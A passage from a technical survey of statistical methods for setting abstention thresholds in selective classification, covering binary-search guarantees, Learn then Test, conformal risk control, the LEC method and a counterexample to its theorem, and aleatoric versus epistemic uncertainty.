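The best-known method for neural networks, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, is older than most of this work. Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced it in 2017 in the paper whose CIFAR-10 results appeared earlier. It replaces the walk along the list with a binary search over the n held-out scores:

1. Sort the held-out examples by uncertainty score and start with the whole list as the search range.
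2. Put the threshold at the middle of the range and count the errors among the accepted examples.
3. Compute the exact upper bound with failure probability δ/⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. If the bound is below the target, continue in the looser half of the range. Otherwise continue in the stricter half.
5. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, output the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 rounds, so each bound has a failure probability of at most δ/13, compared with δ/5,000 under a Bonferroni correction over all the scores. The bound at the last threshold visited may exceed the target, so a careful implementation would return the last threshold whose bound met it.

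Geifman and El-Yaniv ran the search on about 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images with a 1% target and δ = 0.001. The chosen threshold accepted 78.2% of these images, with an error rate of 0.79% and a reported upper bound of 0.99%. On the other 5,000 images, the error rate was 0.92%. They repeated this for targets from 2% to 6%, and the test error always stayed below the reported bound. A guarantee of this kind at such high coverage was new for image classifiers in 2017.

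However, the reported bound does not follow from the other figures. An error rate of 0.79% on 78.2% of 5,000 images is about 31 errors in 3,910 images. For these counts, the binomial equation gives an upper bound of about 1.5% at δ = 0.001/13, and about 1.3% even at δ = 0.001. A bound of 0.99% would correspond to a failure probability of roughly 12%. The test result suggests the true risk was close to 1%, but the counts do not support 99.9% confidence that it was below 1%.

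The proof also has a gap. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds at all the thresholds visited hold simultaneously. The proof sketch applies the binomial bound to each round's threshold as if it were fixed in advance, then adds up the failure probabilities. But only the first threshold, in the middle of the list, is fixed. The second may be a quarter or three quarters of the way along, depending on the labels, and the last could be almost anywhere in the list.

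This matters because the search uses the same labels to choose which thresholds to visit and to compute its bounds. It moves to a looser threshold only after finding few errors at the current one, and the looser threshold accepts all of those examples again. Given that the search has reached the looser threshold, the error count there no longer has the binomial distribution that the bound assumes. A plain union bound would have to cover every threshold the search might visit, so the allowed failure probability would again be divided by thousands.

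Part of the claim still holds if the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance and the true risk always rises as the threshold loosens, so that every safe candidate is stricter than every unsafe one. A search that used the true risks would move to a looser threshold after each safe one and to a stricter threshold after each unsafe one. It would test at most 13 thresholds, and the sequence would not depend on the labels.

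The real search follows this path until a test gives the wrong result. If a safe threshold fails, the search moves to stricter ones, which are all safe, so it can lose coverage but can't certify anything unsafe. If an unsafe threshold passes, the first one to pass must be on the fixed path. The path has at most 13 thresholds, and each unsafe one passes with probability at most δ/13. The log₂ n correction is therefore enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any threshold that passes has a risk within the target.

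This argument doesn't prove the theorem's stronger statement, that the bound printed at every visited threshold is valid. It also fails if the risk falls and then rises as the threshold gets stricter, which can happen when a classifier makes some of its errors with high confidence. The search may then reject a safe threshold and move towards stricter ones that are unsafe, and the labels determine which of those it tests.

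The problem seems to have attracted little published discussion. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the same search with the same correction. *Trust or Escalate* replaces the correction with fixed-sequence testing because the correction may be too conservative, an objection about lost coverage rather than validity. There is little reason to prefer the binary search today, because fixed-sequence testing has a complete proof and does not divide δ, and the extra tests take almost no computing time on a sorted list.

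### Learn then Test

Bonferroni correction and fixed-sequence testing both come from multiple testing, the area of statistics concerned with avoiding false discoveries when testing many hypotheses. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) used multiple testing to build a general framework for choosing the settings of a trained model.

For each candidate threshold τ_j, the framework tests the null hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe, R(τ_j) > α. The evidence against this hypothesis is a p-value. For errors counted as 0 or 1, with k_j errors among m_j accepted examples, it is

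$$p_j=P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(m_j,\alpha)\le k_j\big)$$

The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly at the target α. A small p-value means that an unsafe threshold would rarely produce so few errors. In the running sample, the p-value is about 0.004 with 700 comments accepted and about 0.29 with 800. The p-value is at most δ exactly when the upper bound U_δ is at most α, so the tests and the bounds always agree.

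Rejecting a null hypothesis means declaring a threshold safe. The family-wise error rate is the probability of declaring at least one unsafe threshold safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any procedure that keeps this rate at or below δ gives the high-probability guarantee for every threshold it declares safe. The user can then pick among those thresholds in any way, even by reusing the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

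The framework makes no assumption about the shape of the risk curve. It also works for other losses, given suitable p-values, and for systems with several settings, including pairs of thresholds.

It also allows procedures between the two already described. One runs fixed-sequence tests from several starting points, such as 20 points with δ/20 each, which helps when nobody knows where the safe region begins. Another divides δ among the thresholds at the start and, whenever a threshold passes, moves its share to its neighbours. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first threshold starts with all of δ.

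Angelopoulos and colleagues compared fixed-sequence testing with Bonferroni in a simulation with 5,000 examples and 1,000 candidate settings, where the true risk was acceptable only for settings in the middle of the range. The two methods did equally well at a target of 20%. At 15%, only fixed-sequence testing certified any settings, and at 10% neither method did.

Their selective classification experiment split ImageNet images at random 100 times, each time using 5,000 held-out images to choose the threshold and 45,000 to check it. The target was a 15% error rate among accepted images, with δ = 0.1. The candidate thresholds were 1,001 evenly spaced confidence levels from 0 to 1, excluding any that accepted fewer than 25 held-out images. With 25 accepted, the test at full δ passes with at most one error, so a starting threshold that accepted far fewer could fail and end the sequence even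 if its true error rate were below 15%. Bonferroni over the same grid would need at least 57 accepted images to pass, even with no errors.

They also tried a bound that holds at all thresholds at once, which removes the need for multiple testing, but it was far more conservative in practice. They point out that the user needs only one good threshold, so a guarantee for all of them is stronger than necessary.

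### Choosing on one sample and certifying on another

The site needs no correction if it uses different labels to choose the threshold and to test it. It picks one threshold on a development set, by any method, and computes that threshold's upper bound once on a fresh certification set. Because the choice doesn't depend on the certification labels, the threshold can be treated as fixed, and the exact bound applies at the full δ. The site can search thousands of thresholds on the development set, or try several scores, without loosening the bound.

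Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a Bonferroni correction in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. In their system, a language model produces 32 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a second model translates the most common answers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The system accepts a proved answer only if enough of the 32 solutions support it and no unproved rival has strong support. This rule has three cut-offs, with 125 possible combinations. They set a target error rate of 15% with δ = 0.05 and repeated the experiment on 20 random partitions of the problems.

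With 151 certification problems, the Bonferroni correction certified no combination in any partition. Choosing a combination on 76 development problems and testing it once on the 151 certified it in 12 of the 20 partitions. The zero-error formula explains most of the difference. A test at δ/125 needs 49 accepted answers without an error, while a single test at full δ needs 19. Lean proved an answer for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151, so the system usually could not accept 49 answers.

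When Bourigault and colleagues used a translation model specialized in proofs, Lean proved answers for 79% of problems. The Bonferroni method then succeeded in 17 of the 20 partitions and the single test in all 20, accepting about 48% of problems with 98% accuracy. Having more accepted examples helped the Bonferroni method more than changing the statistical method had helped the original system. The practical gain is less clear, because the most common answer among the 32 solutions was already right about 91% of the time, which meets a 15% error target without rejecting any problems. A proof checked by Lean also certifies only the translated statement. From a manual audit, Bourigault and colleagues estimated that about 43% of the proved statements faithfully represented the original problem.

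The drawback of splitting is that each set is smaller. Suppose the site uses 500 of the 1,000 comments to choose the threshold that accepts 70%, and certifies it on the other 500. About 350 of those are accepted, and the threshold passes the test if at most ten of them are errors. If the true risk is 2.9%, the expected number of errors is also about ten, so the threshold passes only about 58% of the time. This is worse than using all 1,000 comments with either of the earlier methods. With only seven candidates, the corrections are small, and the site does better to keep its labels together. Splitting is more useful when the search is large, or when the development labels already exist for another purpose.

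A single test also provides no second chance if the chosen threshold fails. Trying a slightly stricter threshold on the same certification set would be a second test, and the guarantee covers only the first. The site can make failure less likely by choosing a threshold whose observed risk on the development set is below the target by some margin, not just within it.

The site can also plan several tests from the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe using one part of the data to order the candidate thresholds and another part for fixed-sequence testing in that order. The site might put a cautious threshold first and the one it hopes to use third. If the first two passed and the third failed, it would use the second. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides the labels into three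 sets, one for proposing thresholds, one for certifying a safe starting point and one for extending it. However, its final guarantee is an average over the third set.

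## Thresholds guaranteed on average

High-probability guarantees protect against unlucky held-out samples but lower coverage. In the running sample, they reduce the number of accepted comments from 800 to 700. An on-average guarantee is weaker because it allows some held-out samples to give thresholds whose risk exceeds the target, as long as the average risk across held-out samples does not.

### What the average covers

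For selective risk, the on-average guarantee is

$$\frac{P\big(u(X)\le\hat\tau\ \text{and}\ f(X)\ne Y\big)}{P\big(u(X)\le\hat\tau\big)}\ \le\ \alpha$$

The threshold τ̂ depends on the held-out sample, so both probabilities average over held-out samples as well as new inputs. Suppose that the true risks equal the rates observed in the running sample, the target is 5%, and a method would give these thresholds on five equally likely held-out samples:

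| Held-out sample | Coverage | True selective risk | Accepted errors per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2.0% | 12 |
| B | 70% | 2.9% | 20 |
| C | 80% | 4.5% | 36 |
| D | 80% | 4.5% | 36 |
| E | 90% | 7.0% | 63 |

The five thresholds together accept 3,800 of 5,000 inputs, and 167 of the accepted predictions (4.4%) are wrong, so the method meets the on-average guarantee. It doesn't meet the high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05, because one sample in five gives an unsafe threshold. A site that draws sample E has a 7% error rate for as long as it keeps that threshold. A company that sets separate thresholds for several hundred sites, each from its own held-out sample, may reasonably care more about the overall error rate of 4.4%.

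Neither guarantee implies the other. If 96 samples in 100 gave a risk of exactly 5% and the other four gave 40% at the same coverage, the method would satisfy the high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05. Its average risk, however, would be 6.4%.

### Losses that fall as the threshold tightens

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a simple way to control an average loss. Let L_i(τ) be the loss on held-out example i at threshold τ. The loss must never exceed a known maximum B, and it must never rise as the threshold tightens. The method chooses the loosest threshold that would meet the target even if one additional example had the maximum loss:

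$$\hat\tau=\max\Big\{\tau:\ \frac{L_1(\tau)+\dots+L_n(\tau)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\}$$

The generalized risk, or accepted errors as a share of all inputs, fits this description. Its loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise, and tightening the threshold can only change a 1 to a 0. For a 5% target in the running sample, accepting 800 comments gives (36 + 1)/1,001, or 3.7%, and accepting 900 gives 6.4%, so the method accepts 800. The 1 added to the error count raises the result by only a tenth of a percentage point. An exact 95% upper bound for the same 36 errors would be about 4.7%.

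The proof starts from a pool of all n + 1 examples, including the new one. Let τ′ be the loosest threshold at which the average loss over this pool is at most α. Reordering the pool doesn't change τ′, so if the data are exchangeable, the new example is equally likely to be any member of the pool, and its expected loss at τ′ is at most α. The actual threshold τ̂ is at least as strict as τ′, because its formula gives the new example the worst possible loss. Tightening the threshold from τ′ to τ̂ cannot raise the loss on the new example, so its expected loss at τ̂ is also at most α.

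Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to limit the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model missed, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of splits exceeded 10%, though part of the spread is due to the small test sets, which had only 781 images each.

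Under mild continuity conditions, the average loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the target. With B = 1, the maximum gap is 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 examples and almost four for 50. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, found a way to narrow this gap. In an image classification experiment with 50 held-out examples and a 15% target, their method raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average number of possible labels per answer from 10.8 to 8.9.

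### Why selective risk does not qualify

Selective risk has coverage in its denominator, so it isn't an average loss per input. Multiplying the requirement R ≤ α by coverage turns it into one. The result is a linear loss, which takes three values:

- 0 for a rejected input
- −α for an accepted correct answer
- 1 − α for an accepted error

Selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected linear loss is at most zero, provided the system accepts anything at all. Each correct answer earns a small credit, and each error uses up many credits. With a 5% target, one error cancels the credit from 19 correct answers. In the running sample, the total is the number of errors minus 5% of the number accepted:

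| Comments accepted | Errors | Total linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | −9 |
| 400 | 4 | −16 |
| 600 | 12 | −18 |
| 700 | 20 | −15 |
| 800 | 36 | −4 |
| 900 | 63 | +18 |
| 1,000 | 110 | +60 |

As the threshold tightens from the bottom row upwards, the total falls from 60 to −18 and then rises to −9. A better ranking would not prevent the rise, because rejecting a correct answer always raises its loss from −α to 0. A stricter threshold may therefore have a higher loss on the new example, so the last step of the conformal risk control proof fails.

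Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition their method can fail as badly as the range of the loss allows. Their remedy is to replace each example's loss with its highest value at the current threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but with the linear loss it would make the system reject everything. Every correct answer has a loss of 0 at some stricter threshold, so all the credits disappear and the total can never become negative enough to offset the extra worst-case example.

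### Linear Expectation Constraints

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, proposed to control the linear loss directly. Their method, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), first appeared in December 2025. It chooses the loosest threshold at which the total linear loss on the held-out set is at most −1:

$$\sum_{i:\,u_i\le\tau}(e_i-\alpha)\ \le\ -1$$

Here e_i is 1 if the model is wrong on example i and 0 if it is right. With k errors among m accepted examples, the condition becomes (k + 1)/m ≤ α. LEC is therefore the naive rule with one extra error added to the count. In the running sample, both rules accept 800 comments. With the finer search described earlier, LEC would accept about 813 comments, compared with 818 for the naive rule.

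Wang, Aniri and colleagues tested LEC on language models answering questions and averaged the results over 500 random splits. With a target error rate of 5% on CommonsenseQA, 4.97% of the accepted answers from OpenChat-3.5 were wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LEC accepted 72% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B at the same target, while a method based on exact upper bounds accepted 62%.

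They also stated a theorem that LEC keeps selective risk at or below the target on average if the data are exchangeable. The proof applies the symmetry argument from conformal risk control to the wrong threshold. It equates the expected loss on the new example with the average loss over all n + 1 examples, evaluated at τ̂. But LEC chose τ̂ to make the total loss on the n held-out examples at most −1, without using the new example, so the held-out examples and the new one are no longer interchangeable.

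In conformal risk control, the symmetry argument applies to τ′, which depends equally on all n + 1 examples, and the falling loss connects τ′ to τ̂. LEC has no such connection. *SCOPE* (2026), which applies selective prediction to language models that compare pairs of answers, has the same gap in its proof. It notes that the order of the held-out examples doesn't affect the threshold, which is true but doesn't show that the threshold depends on the new example in the same way as on the held-out ones.

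### Guarantees from stability

In February 2026, Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaced the condition on the loss with a condition on the method that chooses the threshold. Write τ̂₋ᵢ for the threshold obtained after leaving example i out of the pool of n + 1, and τ* for the threshold obtained from the whole pool. The method is β-stable if

$$E\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} g_i(\hat\tau_{-i})\Big]\ \le\ E\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} g_i(\tau^*)\Big]+\beta$$

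where g_i is the linear loss on example i. The left side evaluates each example at a threshold chosen without it, which is the situation of a new input, so by exchangeability it equals the expected loss on a new input. The right side is easier to control, because τ* depends on every example in the average. If the expected loss at τ* is at most −β, the expected loss on a new input is at most zero. For losses that only fall as the threshold tightens, conformal risk control has β = 0, which recovers the original guarantee.

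For selective classification, Angelopoulos proved that

$$\beta=\frac{2\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

is large enough. K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one example leaves the pool. It is small when the running error rate crosses the target steeply and large when that rate hovers near the target for a long stretch. In the running sample, the linear loss grows by about 0.22 per comment after position 800. Removing one accepted error would move the threshold by about four places if the errors were evenly spread, giving a β of about 0.8 percentage points.

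E[K] depends on the unknown population, so Angelopoulos estimated β by the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the held-out data and repeats the calculation on each. No one has yet proved in general that this estimate is reliable here. In an ImageNet experiment with 1,000 held-out images and a 10% target, the estimate of β was 0.006. The error rate was just above 10% without the correction for β and just below 10% with it. Learn then Test was clearly more cautious.

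### What a slack costs at low coverage

Suppose that a proof shows only that the expected linear loss is at most some positive slack β. Let r be the coverage averaged over held-out samples. Then

$$P(\text{accepted and wrong})-\alpha r\le\beta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{selective risk}\le\alpha+\frac{\beta}{r}$$

The linear loss averages excess errors over all inputs, but selective risk averages errors over accepted inputs only, so the possible excess in selective risk is β divided by the coverage. With β = 0.006, that is 1 percentage point at 60% coverage and 6 points at 10% coverage.

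Angelopoulos's Corollary 3, however, states that accepted answers are correct with probability at least 1 − α − β, with no division by coverage. Wang, Ye and colleagues pointed out this discrepancy in November 2026. Both papers average over held-out samples and new inputs in the same way, so a difference in definitions doesn't explain it. The corollary may still hold in many cases, since the formula for β gives a loose bound, but it doesn't follow from the bound on the linear loss. Dividing by coverage is safer until someone proves the corollary separately.

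The bounds that Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) proved in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* must also be divided by coverage. They showed that the excess loss is at most of order √(log m / n) when the threshold comes from a fixed list of m candidates and the data are i.i.d., and that this rate cannot be improved for the conformal risk control rule. With 100 candidates, their bound on the excess before this division is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.8 points for 10,000. The bound is therefore of little use to someone with a 5% target and 1,000 labeled examples.

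### An exact counterexample to LEC

The gap in LEC's proof left open whether its theorem was true. Wang, Ye and colleagues, who include three authors of the LEC paper, settled this with a counterexample. The uncertainty score is uniform between 0 and 1, and it determines whether the model is right:

| Score | Share of inputs | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | All correct |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% | All wrong |
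| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40% | All correct |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | All wrong |

With a 20% target, a threshold is safe if it is at most 0.125 or lies between 0.5 and 0.625. The held-out set has 25 i.i.d. examples. On average, 15 of them score below 0.6 and 2.5 of those are errors, so the total linear loss is −0.5, which is above the required −1. LEC therefore tends to find a threshold when the sample has unusually few errors, and any loss below −1 then lets it accept more examples.

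Suppose that 15 examples score below 0.6 and none falls in the band from 0.1 to 0.2. The total after these 15 is −3, so LEC also accepts the next two examples, both wrong, bringing the total to −1.4. The observed error rate is 2/17, or 12%. The threshold averages about 0.67, and the true selective risk at that threshold is about 26%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues added up the exact results for all 3,276 ways in which 25 examples can fall into the four bands. LEC finds a threshold 46% of the time. If the other cases count as rejecting everything, its average coverage is 26.0% and its selective risk is 20.8%, above the 20% target. The expected linear loss is 0.0021, and dividing it by coverage gives the 0.8-point excess. The data are i.i.d. and so satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which means the theorem is false as stated.

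The excess is small, and the example is artificial, since the researchers chose it after examining 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. They also tested LEC on three question-answering datasets with four models and five target error rates. Its error rate, pooled over 100 random splits, exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 settings, usually by little. The largest excess was on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, where LEC accepted only 2.6% of questions at a 5% target and 7.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. LEC is still a sensible rule of thumb for large held-out sets with reasonable coverage, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

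### Expanding from a safe threshold

The repair by Wang, Ye and colleagues builds up enough negative linear loss to pay for the search. It starts from an anchor, a threshold τ₀ known to be safe by some margin η:

$$\eta=\varphi(\tau_0)\,\big(\alpha-R(\tau_0)\big)$$

An anchor that accepts few inputs has a small margin even if it is very accurate, because the difference between the target and the risk is multiplied by coverage. The candidate thresholds are then the anchor and the next h held-out scores above it, and the method uses the loosest candidate whose total linear loss is at most zero.

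The number h is fixed before anyone looks at the data used for this final search. A new input falls among the extra h places with probability at most h/(n + 1), because its rank among the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be any position. Even if every prediction there were wrong, each would cost only 1 − α. The expected linear loss is therefore at most

$$-\eta\,(1-q)+\frac{(1-\alpha)\,h}{n+1}$$

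where q bounds the chance that the anchor itself fails the check on the final held-out set. The method takes the largest h that keeps this expression at or below zero. In one run with a 20% target, a margin of 0.0806 and 2,738 examples, it allowed 275 extra places. A second version bounds how far the threshold can move, following Angelopoulos's approach, and allowed only 190.

The margin is unknown in practice, so the full procedure needs the three-way data split mentioned earlier. On CommonsenseQA, it took 20 candidate anchors from the scores of 1,095 questions, used 3,834 labelled questions to compute lower bounds on their margins, and ran the final search on another 2,738. The bounds hold for all 20 candidates at once with probability at least 95%, so the user can pick the anchor with the largest lower bound.

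With Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% target, the anchor accepted 67.25% of questions, with an error rate of 5.38%. Expanding from it raised acceptance to 77.52% and the error rate to 7.76%. Of the additional answers, 23.4% were wrong, which is above the target, but the anchor's low error rate left enough reserve to keep the overall rate below 20%. The stability version accepted 74.46% of questions.

These gains look less impressive given that the model's overall error rate was 16%, so answering every question would have met the 20% target. The procedure still rejected more than a fifth of the questions. Much of this rejection came from choosing the anchor with the largest margin. When Wang, Ye and colleagues instead chose the loosest anchor that passed, the system accepted 99.97% of questions. On TriviaQA, where margins were small, expansion raised acceptance only from 37.15% to 38.96% with the same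 model and target.

### Comparison with Learn then Test

Wang, Ye and colleagues also ran Learn then Test on the same data, with exact binomial tests and a Bonferroni correction over the 20 candidates. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, with error rates among accepted answers in brackets:

| Method | Labels used | Accepted at 5% target | Accepted at 10% target | Accepted at 20% target |
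|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEC | 2,738 | 65.8% (5.0%) | 84.6% (9.9%) | 99.96% (16.0%) |
| Anchor alone | 3,834 | 40.1% (1.6%) | 55.4% (3.2%) | 67.3% (5.4%) |
| Anchor with expansion | 6,572 | 40.2% (1.6%) | 58.0% (3.6%) | 77.5% (7.8%) |
| Learn then Test | 2,738 | 55.2% (3.2%) | 76.8% (7.6%) | 99.9% (16.0%) |
| Learn then Test | 6,572 | 58.6% (3.6%) | 79.3% (8.1%) | 99.9% (16.0%) |

Learn then Test accepted more predictions than the anchored method in 51 of the 60 settings. In three settings, neither method accepted any. In the remaining six, Learn then Test accepted about a quarter of a percentage point less, though both methods accepted more than 99.5%. The counts were the same whether Learn then Test used only the labels from the final search or the anchored method's full budget.

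Learn then Test also has the more useful guarantee for a site that sets one threshold, because its 95% confidence applies to the threshold the site gets. The anchored method's 95% confidence applies only to the certification of the anchor. If the certification succeeds, the selective risk is at most α on average over possible final held-out sets, so the risk at the site's own threshold may still exceed α.

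Averaging over failed certifications as well could add an excess of (1 − α)δ divided by coverage, which is about five percentage points at 77.5% coverage with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. Wang, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show no practical advantage over Learn then Test. The repair shows that a finite-sample, on-average guarantee for selective risk is possible, but a site with the same labels would do better with Learn then Test.

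### Choosing the accepted inputs first

Selective risk is difficult to control because the labels determine which inputs the system accepts. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) avoids this by separating acceptance from risk control. The method first accepts a fixed share of inputs using only their scores, and it treats the new input's score the same way as the held-out scores. The accepted held-out examples therefore remain exchangeable with an accepted new input.

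The system gives each accepted input a set of possible labels, and ordinary conformal risk control determines how large the sets must be. The method requires a loss that never increases as the sets grow, and missing the true label is such a loss. The resulting guarantee holds on average over accepted inputs, but the user may receive several labels when they needed one.

Conformal selection instead chooses from a batch of new inputs. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for tasks such as shortlisting drug candidates. For selective prediction, each new input can have the p-value

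$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out errors with scores at most } u(x)}{n+1}$$

A small p-value means that few held-out errors looked as reliable as this prediction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard multiple-testing method, then accepts as many of the lowest-scoring inputs as it can while keeping all their p-values at or below α times the share of the batch accepted. In the running sample, a comment at the 800th position has a p-value of 37/1,001, or 0.037. If about 80% of a new batch scored no higher than this comment, the limit would be 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the procedure would accept that 80%.

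The arithmetic is almost the same as in LEC, except that the share accepted comes from the new batch instead of the held-out set. The guarantee concerns the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of errors among the accepted members of a batch, counted as zero if the procedure accepts none. This average gives small batches the same weight as large ones. If one batch has 10 errors among 100 accepted answers and another has no errors in its single accepted answer, the average fraction is 5%, but almost 10% of all accepted answers are wrong. The cut-off also changes with every batch, so the method suits a site that reviews a day's comments together better than one that must decide on each comment as it arrives.

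## Which errors each kind of uncertainty reveals

All the thresholds so far apply to a single score. A site that computes both a softmax score and a distance could instead set a threshold on each, τ_A for aleatoric and τ_E for epistemic uncertainty, and accept a comment only if both scores are low enough. If the site wants the lowest selective risk and knows the conditional risk of every comment, a second threshold cannot help and may do harm. The case for a second threshold therefore depends on how badly real scores estimate conditional risk and on what the site does with the comments it rejects.

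### Splitting the conditional risk

The conditional risk has two parts:

$$r(x)=r_A(x)+r_E(x)$$

The aleatoric part r_A(x) is the expected loss of the best possible prediction at x, given the true probability of each label. The epistemic part r_E(x), or regret, is the extra loss the actual model has because it makes its prediction without access to those probabilities.

Nobody knows the true label probabilities, so in practice one averages over M models that all fit the training data reasonably well, such as networks trained from different random starts. Let p_j(y|x) be the probability that model j gives to label y, and let p̄(y|x) be the average over the models. For a loss of 1 per error, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, use a decomposition that amounts to

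$$r_A(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j}\Big(1-\max_y p_j(y|x)\Big),\qquad r_E(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j}\max_y p_j(y|x)-\max_y \bar p(y|x)$$

The two parts add up to the softmax score of the averaged model, which is one minus the largest averaged probability. The score therefore estimates the whole conditional risk, not just the aleatoric part.

Here are two invented comments, each scored by ten models. The site predicts "harmless" for both.

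| | Familiar joke | New slang |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being toxic | 0.14 from all ten models | 0.10 from nine models, 0.90 from one |
| Aleatoric part | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.08 |
| Conditional risk | 0.14 | 0.18 |

For the slang, the odd model has a one in ten chance of being right. If that model were known to be right, the site would change its prediction and cut the chance of an error from 0.9 to 0.1. The regret is the expected reduction in the chance of an error, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

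Regret depends on the loss. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image that is a cat with probability 0.9, where the model predicts 0.55. If the loss counts only errors, the model's regret is zero because it still picks the more likely label. Under the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label, its regret is 0.29.

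### The exchange argument

Take the rule that accepts every input with r(x) ≤ t, and compare it with any other rule that has the same coverage. Let G be the inputs that only the threshold rule accepts, and B the inputs that only the other rule accepts. Equal coverage means P(G) = P(B). Every input in G has a conditional risk of at most t, and every input in B has a higher one, so

$$E\big[r(X)\,\mathbf 1\{X\in B\}\big]-E\big[r(X)\,\mathbf 1\{X\in G\}\big]\ \ge\ t\,P(B)-t\,P(G)=0$$

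The left side is the difference between the two rules' accepted errors, as a share of all inputs. Replacing B with G therefore never adds accepted errors, and it removes some whenever B has positive probability. Coverage stays the same, so selective risk falls too.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* proves a version for two classes. If an optimal rule accepts one comment and rejects another, the accepted comment's true probability of being toxic is at least as far from one half as the rejected comment's. Franc and colleagues' theorem covers other losses and any fixed classifier, even a bad one. To reach 70% coverage in the earlier example with three levels of risk, the site accepts the 600 safest comments and each of the next 200 with probability one half.

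The argument does not depend on how r(x) divides into its parts. An error counts the same whether it comes from a vague guideline or an unfamiliar word.

### Diagonal and rectangle

Each comment can be plotted as a point, with r_A on the horizontal axis and r_E on the vertical. A single threshold τ on the sum accepts the triangle under the diagonal line r_A + r_E = τ. Two thresholds accept a rectangle with sides τ_A and τ_E. The riskiest accepted comments lie at its upper right corner, where the conditional risk is τ_A + τ_E. At equal coverage, this corner lies above the diagonal, and the rectangle excludes safer comments near one or both axes.

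The two rules disagree on the joke and the slang. With τ_A = τ_E = 0.12, the rectangle accepts the slang, whose parts are 0.10 and 0.08, and rejects the joke because its aleatoric part is 0.14. A single threshold of 0.16 on the sum accepts the joke and rejects the slang. The single threshold makes the better choice because a thousand comments like the joke would produce 140 errors, while a thousand like the slang would produce 180.

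A different rectangle, with τ_A = 0.15 and τ_E = 0.05, gets this pair right but makes the same mistake on another. It accepts a comment with parts 0.14 and 0.04 and rejects one with parts 0.02 and 0.07, even though the second has half the risk.

The penalty for accepting a square region instead of a triangular one may be small, though. If comments were spread evenly over the relevant part of the plot, the triangle below a diagonal at 0.15 would have a selective risk of 10%, and a square with the same coverage would have a risk of 10.6%. At a risk of 10%, the square would accept about 11% fewer comments than the triangle.

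If the site knew the true label probabilities and each error had a loss of 1, the two shapes could accept the same comments. A prediction with positive regret picks a label that is less likely than some other label, so it is wrong more than half the time. Any single threshold below 0.5 would therefore accept only comments with no regret, and a rectangle with τ_E = 0 could accept exactly those comments. The shapes differ here because the site only has averages over plausible models.

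### Why real scores may need two thresholds

The exchange argument concerns r(x), but a site has only scores. A softmax score lies between 0 and 1, while a squared Mahalanobis distance may be in the hundreds, so if the two were added directly, the softmax score would have almost no effect on the sum. A hybrid score that sums them therefore needs weights and a way to choose them.

The argument still applies to a pair of scores if r(x) is replaced by the average loss among inputs with that pair of values. The best rule accepts the pairs where this average is below a cut-off, and the shape of that region depends on the data. Suppose 1,000 held-out comments divide like this:

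| Softmax score | Distance | Comments | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Low | High | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| High | Low | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| High | High | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The safe region is now a rectangle, because one high score is enough to make a comment risky. A diagonal line would either exclude part of the safe block or include part of a risky one. A threshold on the softmax score alone would also accept the second row, raising the selective risk from 2% to 4.9%.

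A network can produce that second row because its last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and the softmax probabilities depend on how far the top class's sum leads the others. Ignoring constant terms, doubling every feature doubles the lead. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Making the features ten times as large would raise a lead of 2 to 20, and the probability would be about two billionths below 1. The network can therefore assign its highest probabilities to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

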